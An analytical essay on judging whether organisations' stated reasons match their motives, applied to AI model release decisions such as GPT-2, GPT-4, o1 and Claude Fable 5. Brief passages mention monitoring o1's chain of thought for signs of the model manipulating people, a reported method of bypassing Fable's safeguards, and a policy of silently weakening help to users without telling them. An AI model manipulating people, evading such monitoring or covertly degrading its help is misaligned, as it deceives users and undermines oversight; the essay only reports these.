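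Companies for which the shortage was decisive cite it less than a third as often as companies in the earlier example cite safety. The admission is still much stronger evidence, because companies rarely make it when it isn't true. Its likelihood ratio is 10, compared with about 1.2 for the safety statement.

Whether an admission goes against a company's interest depends on the audience. "We have run out of chips" can also mean that customers love the product. If companies for which the shortage was not decisive gave this reason in 15% of cases, the probability that the shortage was decisive for a company that gave it would be only 67%. Elizabeth I also lost little by admitting that she feared Spanish power. An admission about chips also doesn't prove that danger was irrelevant, because the company might have rented more chips for a harmless model.

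### Three executives with three reasons

So far, we have treated the company as a single decision-maker. Suppose instead that three executives decide by majority vote whether to withhold a model. The head of security votes to withhold it because it could help attackers. The head of infrastructure votes the same way because the company lacks compute, and the head of research does so because a rival could use the model's outputs for distillation. Each cares only about their own reason. The vote is 3 to 0, and the company announces that it is withholding the model because it could help attackers.

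If the model had been harmless, the head of security would have voted to release it, but the other two would still have blocked the release by 2 to 1. The vote would also have been 2 to 1 against release if the company had had plenty of compute, or if nobody could have copied the model, so none of the three reasons was decisive by itself. Yet the announcement accurately gives the head of security's reason, and the head of security may well have written it.

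It is hard to say what "the company's reason" for withholding a model was without knowing who had a vote and how many votes were needed, even if each executive's motives are known. If withholding the model required a unanimous vote, each of the three reasons would have been decisive. If the chief executive decided alone, as OpenAI's framework allows, only the chief executive's reasons would count directly, although the other executives might have supplied them.

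The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle made a similar point about legislatures in *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992). He argued that it makes little sense to talk about what a legislature intended by a law, because its members vote for the same bill for different reasons. The outcome may also depend on the order of the votes.

Three options make Shepsle's point about order easier to see. Suppose the head of security likes withholding best, then restricted release, then general release. The head of sales wants restricted release to a few rich customers, then general release, then withholding. The head of research wants general release, then withholding, and likes restricted release least because it would give rivals something to copy and bring in little money. Each option then loses to another by 2 to 1, since withholding beats restricted release, restricted release beats general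 release, and general release beats withholding.

Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the winner. If the executives first compare general release with restricted release, restricted release wins but then loses to withholding. If they first compare restricted release with withholding, withholding wins but then loses to general release. The three executives have the same fears and hopes in both cases. A full explanation of why the company withheld the model would therefore have to include the order of the votes, which an announcement is unlikely to mention.

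This argument is weaker for companies than for parliaments. A handful of executives who work together every day can persuade each other, and a chief executive can usually overrule them. Many groups also never have circular preferences like these. But even without them, people can agree on a decision while disagreeing about the reasons for it.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit asked whether a group can nevertheless have reasons of its own. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), they proved that no voting procedure that meets a few modest conditions can guarantee consistent group judgments on connected questions. For example, suppose the first three executives voted separately on whether the danger, the compute shortage and the risk of distillation each justified withholding the model. Each reason would lose 2 to 1, so the group would have rejected every reason for a decision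 it supports unanimously.

List and Pettit later argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that groups can still be rational agents if they organise themselves suitably. One way is to vote on the reasons and accept whatever decision follows. The three executives would then have to release the model, although none of them wants to. They could instead adopt the danger as the official reason and commit themselves to releasing the model once the safeguards work. If they keep to this while chips are still scarce, the danger has become the company's reason in a meaningful sense, even though only one of them cared about it at the start. If they find a new excuse to wait, the danger was only the head of security's reason.

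### Principles that bind people who don't hold them

An executive who cites safety without meaning it may still have to act as if safety mattered. The historian Quentin Skinner made a similar argument about Viscount Bolingbroke, who led the opposition to Britain's chief minister, Sir Robert Walpole, in the 1720s and 1730s.

Bolingbroke accused Walpole of corruption and of relying on a standing army. There were grounds to doubt his sincerity. The Spectator (1969) described him as an avowed Tory who was exploiting old Whig theory, the ideas of the party he opposed. The historian Lewis Namier had little patience with political principles in general. According to Skinner's *Moral principles and social change*, Namier argued that politicians profess ideals to make their conduct look better, and that these ideals therefore play no part in causing it.

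Skinner replied that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Suppose Bolingbroke only wanted power. Many people at the time regarded organised opposition to the king's ministers as disloyal, so he had to show that he was acting on a principle those people respected. The defence of English liberty was such a principle. According to the political theory of the day, absolute rulers used corruption and standing armies to crush popular liberties, so he had to attack both. Namier's followers called Bolingbroke's ideas "flapdoodle", according to a review of Skinner's work in the New York Review of Books, but never asked why he chose those ideas over others.

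Skinner made this point more generally in a passage quoted in *Quentin Skinner* (Edling and Mörkenstam, 1995). He argued that someone who wants to get his way and look legitimate has to find suitable words for his plans, but also faces the problem of "tailoring his projects in order to fit the available normative language". A principle can therefore affect what people do without being their motive, because it makes some actions too hard to justify.

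The evidence that the principle limited Bolingbroke is indirect. In *Augustan party politics and Renaissance constitutional thought* (2002), Skinner wrote that his main aim was to show that his theory best explained the known facts, not to supply new information. Bolingbroke's speeches would look much the same if he had sincerely feared for English liberty. The best evidence would be something he wanted to do but gave up because he couldn't defend it.

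We can more easily see a principle limit someone when it conflicts with what they want to do. Armitage, in *A Patriot for Whom?*, notes that "patriotism" was a popular slogan among opponents of the government, and was a liability only for politicians like the elder Pitt, who professed it in opposition and then behaved differently in government. Opposition politicians had no jobs to hand out when they denounced corruption, but their old speeches became awkward once they were in office.

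Lind is in a similar position. While she has no chips, she loses nothing by announcing that she is holding the model back until the safeguards are ready. Suppose the chips arrive in October but the safeguards won't be ready until December. If she launches in October, customers and employees will ask why the model has suddenly become safe enough to sell. Even if she never cared about the danger, she may wait until December to avoid that embarrassment. Her stated reason would then have changed the launch date even though it wasn't her motive in May.

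This is reassuring for people who mainly want to know whether the company will behave cautiously, but less helpful for those who want to know what its leaders care about. If insincere executives also have to keep their word, keeping it is weaker evidence of sincerity. In the numerical example, this would raise the 20% figure for companies giving up revenue when safety was not decisive, and so lower the probability that safety was decisive.

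Lind could also keep her principle and change what she says it requires. She might say that the danger has passed because the infrastructure team has added a filter, or that hospitals will be safer if their own security staff can use the model. In the introduction to *Visions of Politics*, Skinner himself described language as both a constraint and a resource that people can use to reshape their world. A promise to wait until an outside laboratory has failed to break the safeguards is much harder to reinterpret than a vague promise to act "safely", because everyone can see whether the laboratory has succeeded.

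### The uses of hypocrisy

The political theorist Jon Elster called a related effect "the civilising force of hypocrisy". In *Deliberation and Constitution Making* (1998), he discussed the convention that drafted the American constitution in secret in 1787 and the French assembly that debated a constitution in public from 1789. People speaking in public find it hard to say they want something because it benefits them, so they have to argue that it is good for everybody. This can change what they ask for.

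Elster gave two reasons for this. Speakers who have used a principle when it suited them look bad if they drop it when it doesn't. They also look bad if the principle fits their interests too perfectly. Wealthy people who want to keep the poor from voting might therefore propose a literacy test instead of a property requirement, even though the test would also exclude some of the rich.

Lind would face the same difficulty if she announced that the safeguards would be ready on exactly the day the chips were due. To avoid suspicion, she might choose a date a month later and lose a month's revenue. The delay would give the public an extra month of safety, but it would be weak evidence of her sincerity, since a clever hypocrite would make the same small sacrifice. Losing a year's revenue would be better evidence, if she had the chips to earn it.

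The pressure to be consistent works only if the audience remembers what the speaker said before and can do something about it. It can also make people stick to a position after they have stopped believing it. James Madison, a delegate to the U.S. Constitutional Convention, later said that if the delegates had committed themselves publicly at first, they would have felt obliged to maintain their positions. A company that has publicly called a model too dangerous to release may similarly withhold it after the evidence has changed, and that decision would then be a poor guide to what its leaders believe.

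Elster recognised that people can usually find some version of the common good that matches their interests. A company can cite safety whether it wants to delay a model or release it, by saying that attackers might misuse the model or that defenders need it. Its leaders are more constrained if they have already rejected one of these arguments in public, for example by criticising a competitor who used it.

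### Reasons people have learned to give

Skinner and Elster both allow that people may hide a motive and state a more respectable one. The sociologist C. Wright Mills was more doubtful about hidden motives. In *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive* (1940), he argued that people mostly talk about their motives when somebody questions their actions, or when they expect somebody to. They learn from those around them which answers will satisfy the questioner, and they use the same answers to explain their actions to themselves.

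C. Wright Mills gave the example of a medieval monk who wrote that he had fed a poor but pretty woman for the glory of God. Modern readers suspect that he was attracted to her. Mills thought they do so because sexual motives are prominent in their own society, not because they understand the monk better. Outsiders who assume that an AI company really withheld a model for money may be making the same mistake. They might be right, but money seeming more realistic to them is not evidence that it was the company's motive.

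He also thought that finding an acceptable reason can help cause an action. Before acting, people may ask themselves what others will say, and give up if they can't think of a good answer. A good answer can also win allies. Lind's engineers might work all summer on safeguards because they believe the model is dangerous, but not if she had told them only about a late delivery of chips. Her stated reason would then affect what the company does even if her actual motive was different.

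Whether a reason was decisive depends on what the company would have done without it, and this doesn't depend on how its leaders talk. C. Wright Mills doubted that investigators could ever get past what people say about their motives to the motives themselves, but he went too far if he meant that there is nothing behind the words to discover. If Lind's firm had received its chips in May and launched the model that week, she would have shown that the danger was not enough to stop her, however she had learned to talk about her motives.

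Speakers can also give different reasons to different audiences, much as governments do in Simon and Brock's account. Lind may tell the public about the danger and her investors about the chips, and be honest with both. She will have more trouble if a journalist obtains the investor letter and asks her which reason set the date.

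## Studies in which the stated reason could be checked

To measure how often people give the wrong reason for a decision, researchers need independent evidence of what influenced it. In a laboratory, psychologists can introduce the influence themselves. Researchers who study companies need a confidential document to compare with a public statement on the same subject, and they rarely get one.

### Explaining one's own choices

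Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

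People also credited influences that had no effect. In another experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The cut made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the scene's impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour by choosing a plausible cause, not by remembering what went on in their minds. On their account, people are right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible.

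In a third experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being friendly, and half saw him being rigid and distrustful. Most of those who saw the unfriendly version found his accent, looks and mannerisms irritating, while most of the others found them attractive. The first group insisted that these features had made them dislike him, but in fact it was their dislike that affected how they saw the features. Vera Lind could make the same mistake. If the chip shortage affected how she saw the test result, she could later sincerely remember that the result made her want the delay.

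Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't tell us how often people are wrong in ordinary life. (They were not good at finding them. Most of the influences they had expected to work turned out to have no effect.)

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at the time in 46 of 354 cases, or 13%. The figure was no higher than 26% even when the team included everyone who said afterwards that they had noticed.

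Some explanations could only have been about the wrong face, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman praised the other woman's dark hair. Others fitted only the original choice. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest. A listener could not have picked out the mistaken explanations by how sincere they sounded, which matters to anyone judging an executive's honesty from an interview.

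### Whether people really fail to notice

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report what they paid attention to if someone asks soon enough and about a particular occasion. People have no memory of things they never paid attention to, so they guess when asked about them. Shoppers who paid no attention to the stockings' position could not have remembered it as an influence. Ericsson and Simon therefore thought it a mistake to conclude from such experiments that people generally have no memory of how they reached a decision.

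Ericsson and Simon cited evidence that people report their reasons much more accurately under good conditions. In one experiment, people sorted cards and gave a reason each time, and the reason fitted what they had just done on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. Ericsson and Simon also quoted the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that such a report is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains", and not for what it omits.

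*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that the usual reading of the stockings experiment confuses the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, which people can observe in themselves. A shopper may know that she compared the feel of the fabric without knowing that the stockings' position influenced the comparison. Position would then be like Othello's jealousy, which explains what he did but was not his reason for doing it. The objection is fair, but any difference in quality the shopper thought she had found did not exist.

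Recent experiments have also cast doubt on whether people fail to notice switched choices. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes how University of Tübingen researchers ran a version on a computer, without card tricks, and measured how far people's pupils widened. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the computer later showed each of them the wrong one eight times. They objected to 56% of the switches at the time. After the researchers explained the switches and asked which photographs had been wrong, they correctly identified 84%. Their pupils had also widened at switches they had said nothing about, which suggests surprise.

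Ten of the 41 never objected. Nine of these said they had thought the switches were part of the experiment, and eight of the ten said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen. They knew they had not chosen it, but explained it anyway because somebody had asked them to. This is more like a spokesperson having to justify a decision that other people made than like self-deception.

The evidence for silent noticing was weaker in the second experiment, which used black-and-white faces like those in the original study. The 23 participants neither reported nor later identified about a quarter of the switches. The Tübingen team also acknowledged that its results may not fully apply to experiments with a live card trick. *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* describes an online experiment in which people still accepted some choices that weren't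 theirs after the researchers had told them to look out for false ones. Some people probably miss the switch, while others notice but keep quiet.

How much people trust the person asking also affects whether they report a switch. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, interrupted their experiment with a fake computer error and had an actor fix it. When the actor seemed incompetent, 44% of participants reported the next switch, compared with 11% when he seemed competent. The difference had faded by the last switch, a few trials later.

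The most encouraging results come from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine features such as size or kitchen quality. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films.

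About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. The participants were also more accurate about themselves than observers who had seen all their choices, so they were probably not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour. People evidently can know what influenced their choices, at least when every consideration is in plain view and they have no reason to hide any.

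### From the laboratory to the boardroom

A decision to withhold a model is more like choosing a home than choosing stockings. Executives can see the main considerations, such as test results, chip deliveries and expected revenue, may argue about them for weeks, and can reread the minutes afterward. If Ericsson and Simon are right, they are unlikely to overlook a chip shortage the way shoppers overlooked the stockings' position.

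Other differences make executives' reports less reliable than the shoppers'. An executive may explain the decision months later, after repeating the official reason many times. She also has a reputation to protect, whereas the shoppers had nothing to gain by praising one pair of stockings. Meeting minutes record the arguments people made, which may not include what persuaded them. For example, the head of infrastructure might talk about hospitals because that argument wins votes.

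The people who chose homes had weighed the same nine features 100 times, so they could also say how much each one mattered. A chief executive makes only a few release decisions this important, and may never have had to separate danger from cost. Lind could accurately report that she thought about both the attack and the chips, and still be wrong about how much each counted.

A one-off decision is also hard to check. Nisbett and Wilson learned that position mattered by comparing the choices of 52 people. If they had watched only one shopper pick the pair on the right and praise its quality, they would have had no grounds to contradict her. Outsiders who doubt an honest executive's account usually have only one decision to examine, too. The experiments are a reason to treat the account as fallible, but they don't show what the true motive was, or even that the account is wrong.

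### What drug companies left out

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides not to approve a drug application in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. For many years these letters were mostly confidential, so investors and patients relied on the company's own announcement. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015) checked 61 of these letters against the companies' press releases. The researchers had access to the letters through the FDA, where Lurie worked.

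The sample was unusually good because it included every application for which the FDA's drug centre first issued such a letter between August 2008 and June 2013. Of these applications, 48 were for new drugs and 13 were for biologics (medicines such as vaccines and antibodies) (Karst and Torrente, 2015, *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*). The researchers divided each letter and press release into statements, sorted them by subject, and checked which statements in the letter had a match in the press release.

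Companies issued no press release about 11 of the 61 letters, and their press releases about another 13 did not match any of the FDA's statements (Rapaport, 2015, *Public Rarely Knows Why FDA Rejects New Drugs*). In these 24 cases, the public learned none of the FDA's reasons from a company press release. The table shows what companies disclosed across all 61.

| What the FDA wrote | Number | Matched in a press release |
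|---|---|---|
| Statements of any kind | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about whether the drug works | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters asking for a new clinical trial | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

The 14% figure makes the companies look somewhat worse than they were, because it gives a minor complaint about manufacturing the same weight as a serious side effect. The average letter contained about 11 statements, and a company could leave out several minor ones without misleading anybody. But leaving out the deaths is hard to defend. Companies were much more willing to mention that the FDA wanted a new trial, perhaps because investors would soon notice the cost and delay.

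Readers could also learn little from a company's silence. Seven of the 61 FDA letters (11%) reported more deaths among treated patients, and only one company mentioned this. In the 60 cases where the company didn't mention extra deaths, the FDA had reported them in six (10%). Silence therefore justified lowering the estimated chance of such a report by only about one percentage point.

Lurie described the statements in the companies' press releases as "typically accurate" but incomplete, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2015). Readers could have filled the gaps from the letters, but Doshi (2015) pointed out in *The many problems of the research enterprise* that no company published them.

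A later study found even less disclosure at an earlier stage, when the FDA refuses to review an application because it is too deficient. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, examined 103 such refusals and found that companies had disclosed only 16 of them, and only 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons (5%). If those 16 letters gave an average number of reasons, about 100 in total, then companies that disclosed a refusal gave roughly a third of the reasons for it, and most of the undisclosed reasons were for refusals that companies never disclosed.

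The FDA had an interest in the result of the 2015 study. Karst and Torrente presented the study as part of the agency's campaign to release the letters, and a finding that companies' announcements were incomplete helped its case. Outsiders could not repeat the comparison at the time, but they now can for newer letters, because the FDA published a set in July 2025. In September it announced that it would release new letters in real time and posted 89 previously unpublished ones, according to sources listed by the drug-safety newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills.

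Companies now write their announcements knowing that anyone may soon read the FDA's version, much as rulers knew that printers might publish the enemy's reply alongside their manifesto. If Tischer's argument about manifestos applies here, the announcements should become more complete. Researchers could test this by repeating the 2015 count on announcements made since September 2025. The result would measure how much the prospect of exposure improves what companies say, which would be useful well beyond medicine.

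However, neither FDA study measured how honestly companies describe their own motives. The FDA made the decisions and explained them in letters, and the companies only had to repeat its reasons. A company that explains why it withheld its own AI model has more freedom in what it says, because there may be no such letter to compare its explanation with.

### Comparing what a company says in public and in private

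Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, who study the history of climate science and its opponents, made a similar comparison for the oil company ExxonMobil in 2017. Journalists had reported that the company's scientists understood climate change decades ago while the company cast doubt on it in public. ExxonMobil accused the journalists of cherry-picking and invited people to read the documents. Supran and Oreskes did, and classified 187 texts, including internal papers, scientific articles and paid advertisements in the New York Times, by whether each one accepted or doubted that climate change was real and caused by humans.

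Of the documents that took a position, about 80% of the internal ones and 83% of the peer-reviewed articles accepted human-caused climate change. Only 12% of the advertisements did, while 81% expressed doubt. Using the same categories for internal and public documents makes it harder to cherry-pick a damning memo and an unrepresentative advertisement, though the result still depends on which documents survive and how the researchers classify them.

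ExxonMobil and a content-analysis expert it had hired criticised the study. One of their better objections was that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999. Many of the advertisements came from Mobil and most of the internal documents from Exxon, so the contrast might have been between two companies that disagreed. Supran and Oreskes replied in 2020 with more documents, arguing that Mobil had also been involved in mainstream climate research while its advertisements questioned the science, and that Exxon had also expressed doubt publicly. This answers much of the objection, but scientists wrote the articles and other employees wrote the advertisements, so the texts still may not reveal what the executives who approved the advertisements believed.

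Even if they did, the method compares what a company said with what its people believed, which doesn't show why it ran the advertisements. Protecting its profits is the obvious motive, but a count of statements about the climate can't establish it. The same method would miss what was wrong with Lind's announcement. Her firm's internal reports and its public statement would agree completely that the model could attack hospitals, even though that danger had made no difference to the October date.

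### When danger is good for business

Drug companies had a reason to play down safety problems, since a dangerous drug is worth less, but an AI company that withholds a model may gain publicity by emphasising the danger. The FDA studies therefore don't show that AI companies mention only about one safety problem in seven, or that a company which mentions one must be unusually candid.

The drug companies mostly told the truth but left out what would have hurt them. AI companies are more likely to share that habit than to leave out the same subject. They might omit that they are short of chips, that a product is expensive to run or that it doesn't work well yet. A critic checking whether an announcement is misleading will therefore often do better to look for a missing reason than to try to prove the stated one false.

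There seems to be no comparable rate of agreement for AI companies. To calculate one, researchers would need several years of confidential records giving each company's reasons for every decision to withhold or delay a model. The few internal records that have become public cannot replace these, because leaks and lawsuits tend to involve decisions that went badly.

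## What the companies' published reasons show on their own

Without confidential records, outsiders studying why a company released or withheld a model have to start from what it published. Repgen lacked such records for most wars, and sorted them by the justifications rulers gave. AI companies' published reasons can be sorted the same way, and at least seven types recur.

- Misuse: In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company announced in February of that year that it was withholding the full version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, because of possible "malicious applications".
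- Time for defenders: In May 2019, OpenAI shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with partners, some of them in the security community, who were working to prepare society for such models.
- Gradual public adaptation: In the same update, OpenAI explained that it was releasing GPT-2 in stages to give people time to assess the models and discuss their effects.
- Unfinished testing: In August 2026, OpenAI told Axios that it would expand its testing of Astra before any release.
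- Avoiding a race: In June 2026, Anthropic limited the help that its model Claude Fable 5 gives with building other advanced models, because it did not want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards.
- Openness as protection: In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would help the world use AI "more evenly and safely", in a letter quoted in LWN's *Zuckerberg: Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*.
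- National security: In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. It explained that the US government had cited national security in ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, according to a notice that Stratechery quoted.

The last case is unusual because Anthropic disagreed with the reason it reported. It attributed the shutdown to a government order that it had to obey, which the government had justified on national security grounds. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and replied that the method had turned up only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The notice is strong evidence that the order caused the shutdown, because Anthropic had little reason to invent an order it disliked and the government could have denied giving one. It is weaker evidence about the shutdown's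 extent, because the order covered only foreign nationals, and readers have to take Anthropic's word that complying meant cutting off everyone.

Few stated reasons for release decisions are this easy to check. In most cases the company both makes the decision and explains it, so readers have to look for clues in the wording, in what the company adds later and in how one text compares with another.

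### GPT-2 and the move to staged release

OpenAI's February 2019 post listed ways people might misuse GPT-2, such as writing misleading news articles or impersonating others online. The company released a version 8% the size of the full model and withheld the training data and most of the code. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

In May OpenAI published a version of the model about a quarter of the full size and began calling its policy "staged release". MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's stance. In February the company had mainly explained why it was withholding a model, while in May it mainly explained why it was releasing one slowly. But the February post had already said that withholding the model would give AI researchers more time to discuss its implications, and had promised a further public discussion in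 six months. The two texts therefore show a change of emphasis. OpenAI's leaders may have changed their minds, or found a better name for what they had intended all along.

The May update is more useful for predicting what OpenAI would do next. In it, OpenAI listed considerations behind the latest release, including the demand for beneficial uses and how soon others would build something similar. OpenAI also said that many groups could already train a model as capable as the one it was publishing. A reader could have inferred that OpenAI would release the larger versions as other groups caught up.

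According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI later reported that it knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, and that it had found no malicious uses of the versions it had released. It published the full model in November 2019. That decision fits the considerations OpenAI had listed in May, but it would also make sense for a company that had enjoyed the attention and had nothing more to gain by waiting.

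OpenAI's critics could also point to the line in the February post that invited readers excited about advanced language models to apply for a job. The line shows that OpenAI expected some readers to be potential recruits, but not that it withheld GPT-2 to impress them, since many companies add such a line to almost anything they publish.

### When OpenAI named its competitors

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing the model's size, hardware, training data or training method. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributes the secrecy to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. The company also said it would give more details to outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness. It did not say whether competition or safety had mattered more.

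Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, was more forthcoming. He told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but that this would change as models became more powerful (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). He also told Kahn (2023) that competition was the primary reason, in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says ...*.

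Two interviews with the same man in the same week count as little more than one statement, but that statement is fairly strong evidence. OpenAI's founders had promised in 2015 to "freely collaborate" with others, and people were already joking that the company should change its name. Admitting that it kept secrets mainly for business reasons invited more such jokes. But the admission may also have pleased investors, because it implied that GPT-4 was worth copying.

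Sutskever's remark about competition also covers only the technical details. He defended releasing GPT-4 on different grounds, arguing that the model's safeguards and OpenAI's monitoring were good enough. His remark therefore doesn't show that competition determined when the public got GPT-4.

Some observers suspected that OpenAI kept its training data secret partly to avoid copyright lawsuits, a motive that neither the report nor Sutskever's answers mentioned. When Vincent asked about this, Sutskever replied that training data is technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as it withheld the model's size. He did not reply when asked whether the company could rule out that the data included pirated material. His silence doesn't show that fear of a lawsuit influenced the decision to withhold the data. Such a fear would explain it, but lawyers often tell executives not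 to answer such questions, whatever the answer is.

OpenAI named competition again in September 2024, when it introduced o1. This model writes out a "chain of thought", a series of intermediate steps, before it answers a question, but OpenAI decided to show users only a summary. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that the company might one day want to monitor the chain for signs that the model was manipulating somebody. Monitoring works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI could not train the chain to follow its content rules. The chain might therefore contain things that OpenAI did not want users to see.

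OpenAI added that it had weighed several factors, including user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring. It did not explain what it meant by competitive advantage. The programmer Simon Willison took it to mean that the company wanted to stop others from training their models on o1's reasoning, a practice known as distillation (Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*).

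OpenAI gave monitoring most of a paragraph and competition two words. Length is a poor guide to how much each reason counted, because few readers had heard of monitoring a chain of thought, while most already understood competition. The steps of the argument are a better guide. Monitoring is a reason to leave the chain untrained, but OpenAI could have done that and still shown it to everyone. Hiding it required the further claim that users should not see untrained text. Fear of copying, by contrast, is a direct reason to hide the chain. Competition could therefore have been a large part of OpenAI's motive, but readers can't tell from the post whether the company would have shown the chains if nobody had been able to copy them.

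In both cases OpenAI was withholding technical information, and most people accept that companies have trade secrets. Two texts from one company can't establish a rule, but they show that an AI company will sometimes state a commercial motive when it expects its audience to tolerate that motive.

### Meta's case for openness

Sutskever also told Vincent that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly, and that in a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Four months later, Meta released its Llama 2 model free for research and commercial use (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*).

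In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that openness would keep a few companies from accumulating too much power and would make AI safer for society. He also gave a business reason. Meta had long had to build its services on Apple's closed platform, an experience he called a "major reason" for wanting open AI, according to Shibu (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' ...*. If the leading AI models were open, no rival could put Meta in that position again.

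OpenAI and Meta cited safety to justify opposite policies. Both could have been sincere, since people reasonably disagree about whether to worry more about attackers or concentrated power. But each company's view of safety also suited its business. OpenAI sold access to its models, so it would have lost money if others could copy them. Meta earned most of its money from advertising and could afford to give a model away.

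Zuckerberg qualified his position a year later in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), writing that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took this as a sign that the company might be preparing to scale back its openness.

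The new wording gave Meta more freedom because it did not specify what being careful would involve. Meta could publish every model or none and still claim to have been careful. The statement would probably read the same whether Zuckerberg had become more worried as models improved or openness had become less useful to Meta.

By 2026 Zuckerberg was writing more about power. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* counted the phrases in his 2026 letter and found "balance of power" 23 times, "open source" 16 times and "national security" eight times. The count is a small version of what Hathaway and colleagues did with war manifestos, and it is good evidence of which arguments Zuckerberg expected to persuade people. The absence of advertising is weaker evidence than it seems, because a chief executive writing about the future of humanity would probably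 leave it out whether or not it was on his mind.

### Two policies at the launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a little over a week after filing confidentially for a share sale. Fable is the public version of Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the two models are identical except for the limits on what Fable will help with. The launch included two policies that Anthropic justified on safety grounds but critics found suspiciously good for its business.

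Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company would keep all users' prompts and the models' replies for 30 days "for trust and safety purposes". Paying users of earlier models had been able to opt out, as some regulated industries must. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reported that Anthropic wanted the data to detect new kinds of attack and to block fewer harmless requests by mistake, and that it promised to delete the data afterwards and not to train models on it.

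Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, was sceptical. Records of real use are among the most valuable data for improving a company's models, and Anthropic had kept access to them rather than, for example, storing them with a third party. Thompson suspected that if customers did not leave in large numbers, Anthropic would eventually train on the data and again cite safety as the reason.

Customers did object. In September, Anthropic introduced a system that it said gave them the same privacy they would have if it kept no data, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch ...*. Anthropic could still police malicious use, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) noted.

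Anthropic backed down within three months, which fits somewhat better with mainly wanting to catch attackers than with mainly wanting training data. The change gave up much of the training benefit, but Anthropic could still catch attackers while annoying fewer customers. This outcome doesn't refute Thompson, because his forecast was conditional on customers putting up with the policy, and they didn't. A company with both motives would probably also have backed down.

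The other policy, disclosed in a paragraph of Fable's 319-page system card, was harder to find. Fable would deliberately give weaker help with building frontier language models, and users would not be told. Anthropic could, for instance, alter a user's request before it reached the model or adjust the model's internal workings. The company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. By contrast, when Fable declined questions about hacking or biology, users were told that a less capable model was answering.

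In the system card, Anthropic said it limited the model out of concern about speeding up AI development in general, and in particular about helping developers who might build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". In the same passage, it noted that its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. A safety argument and a commercial rule therefore supported the same restriction.

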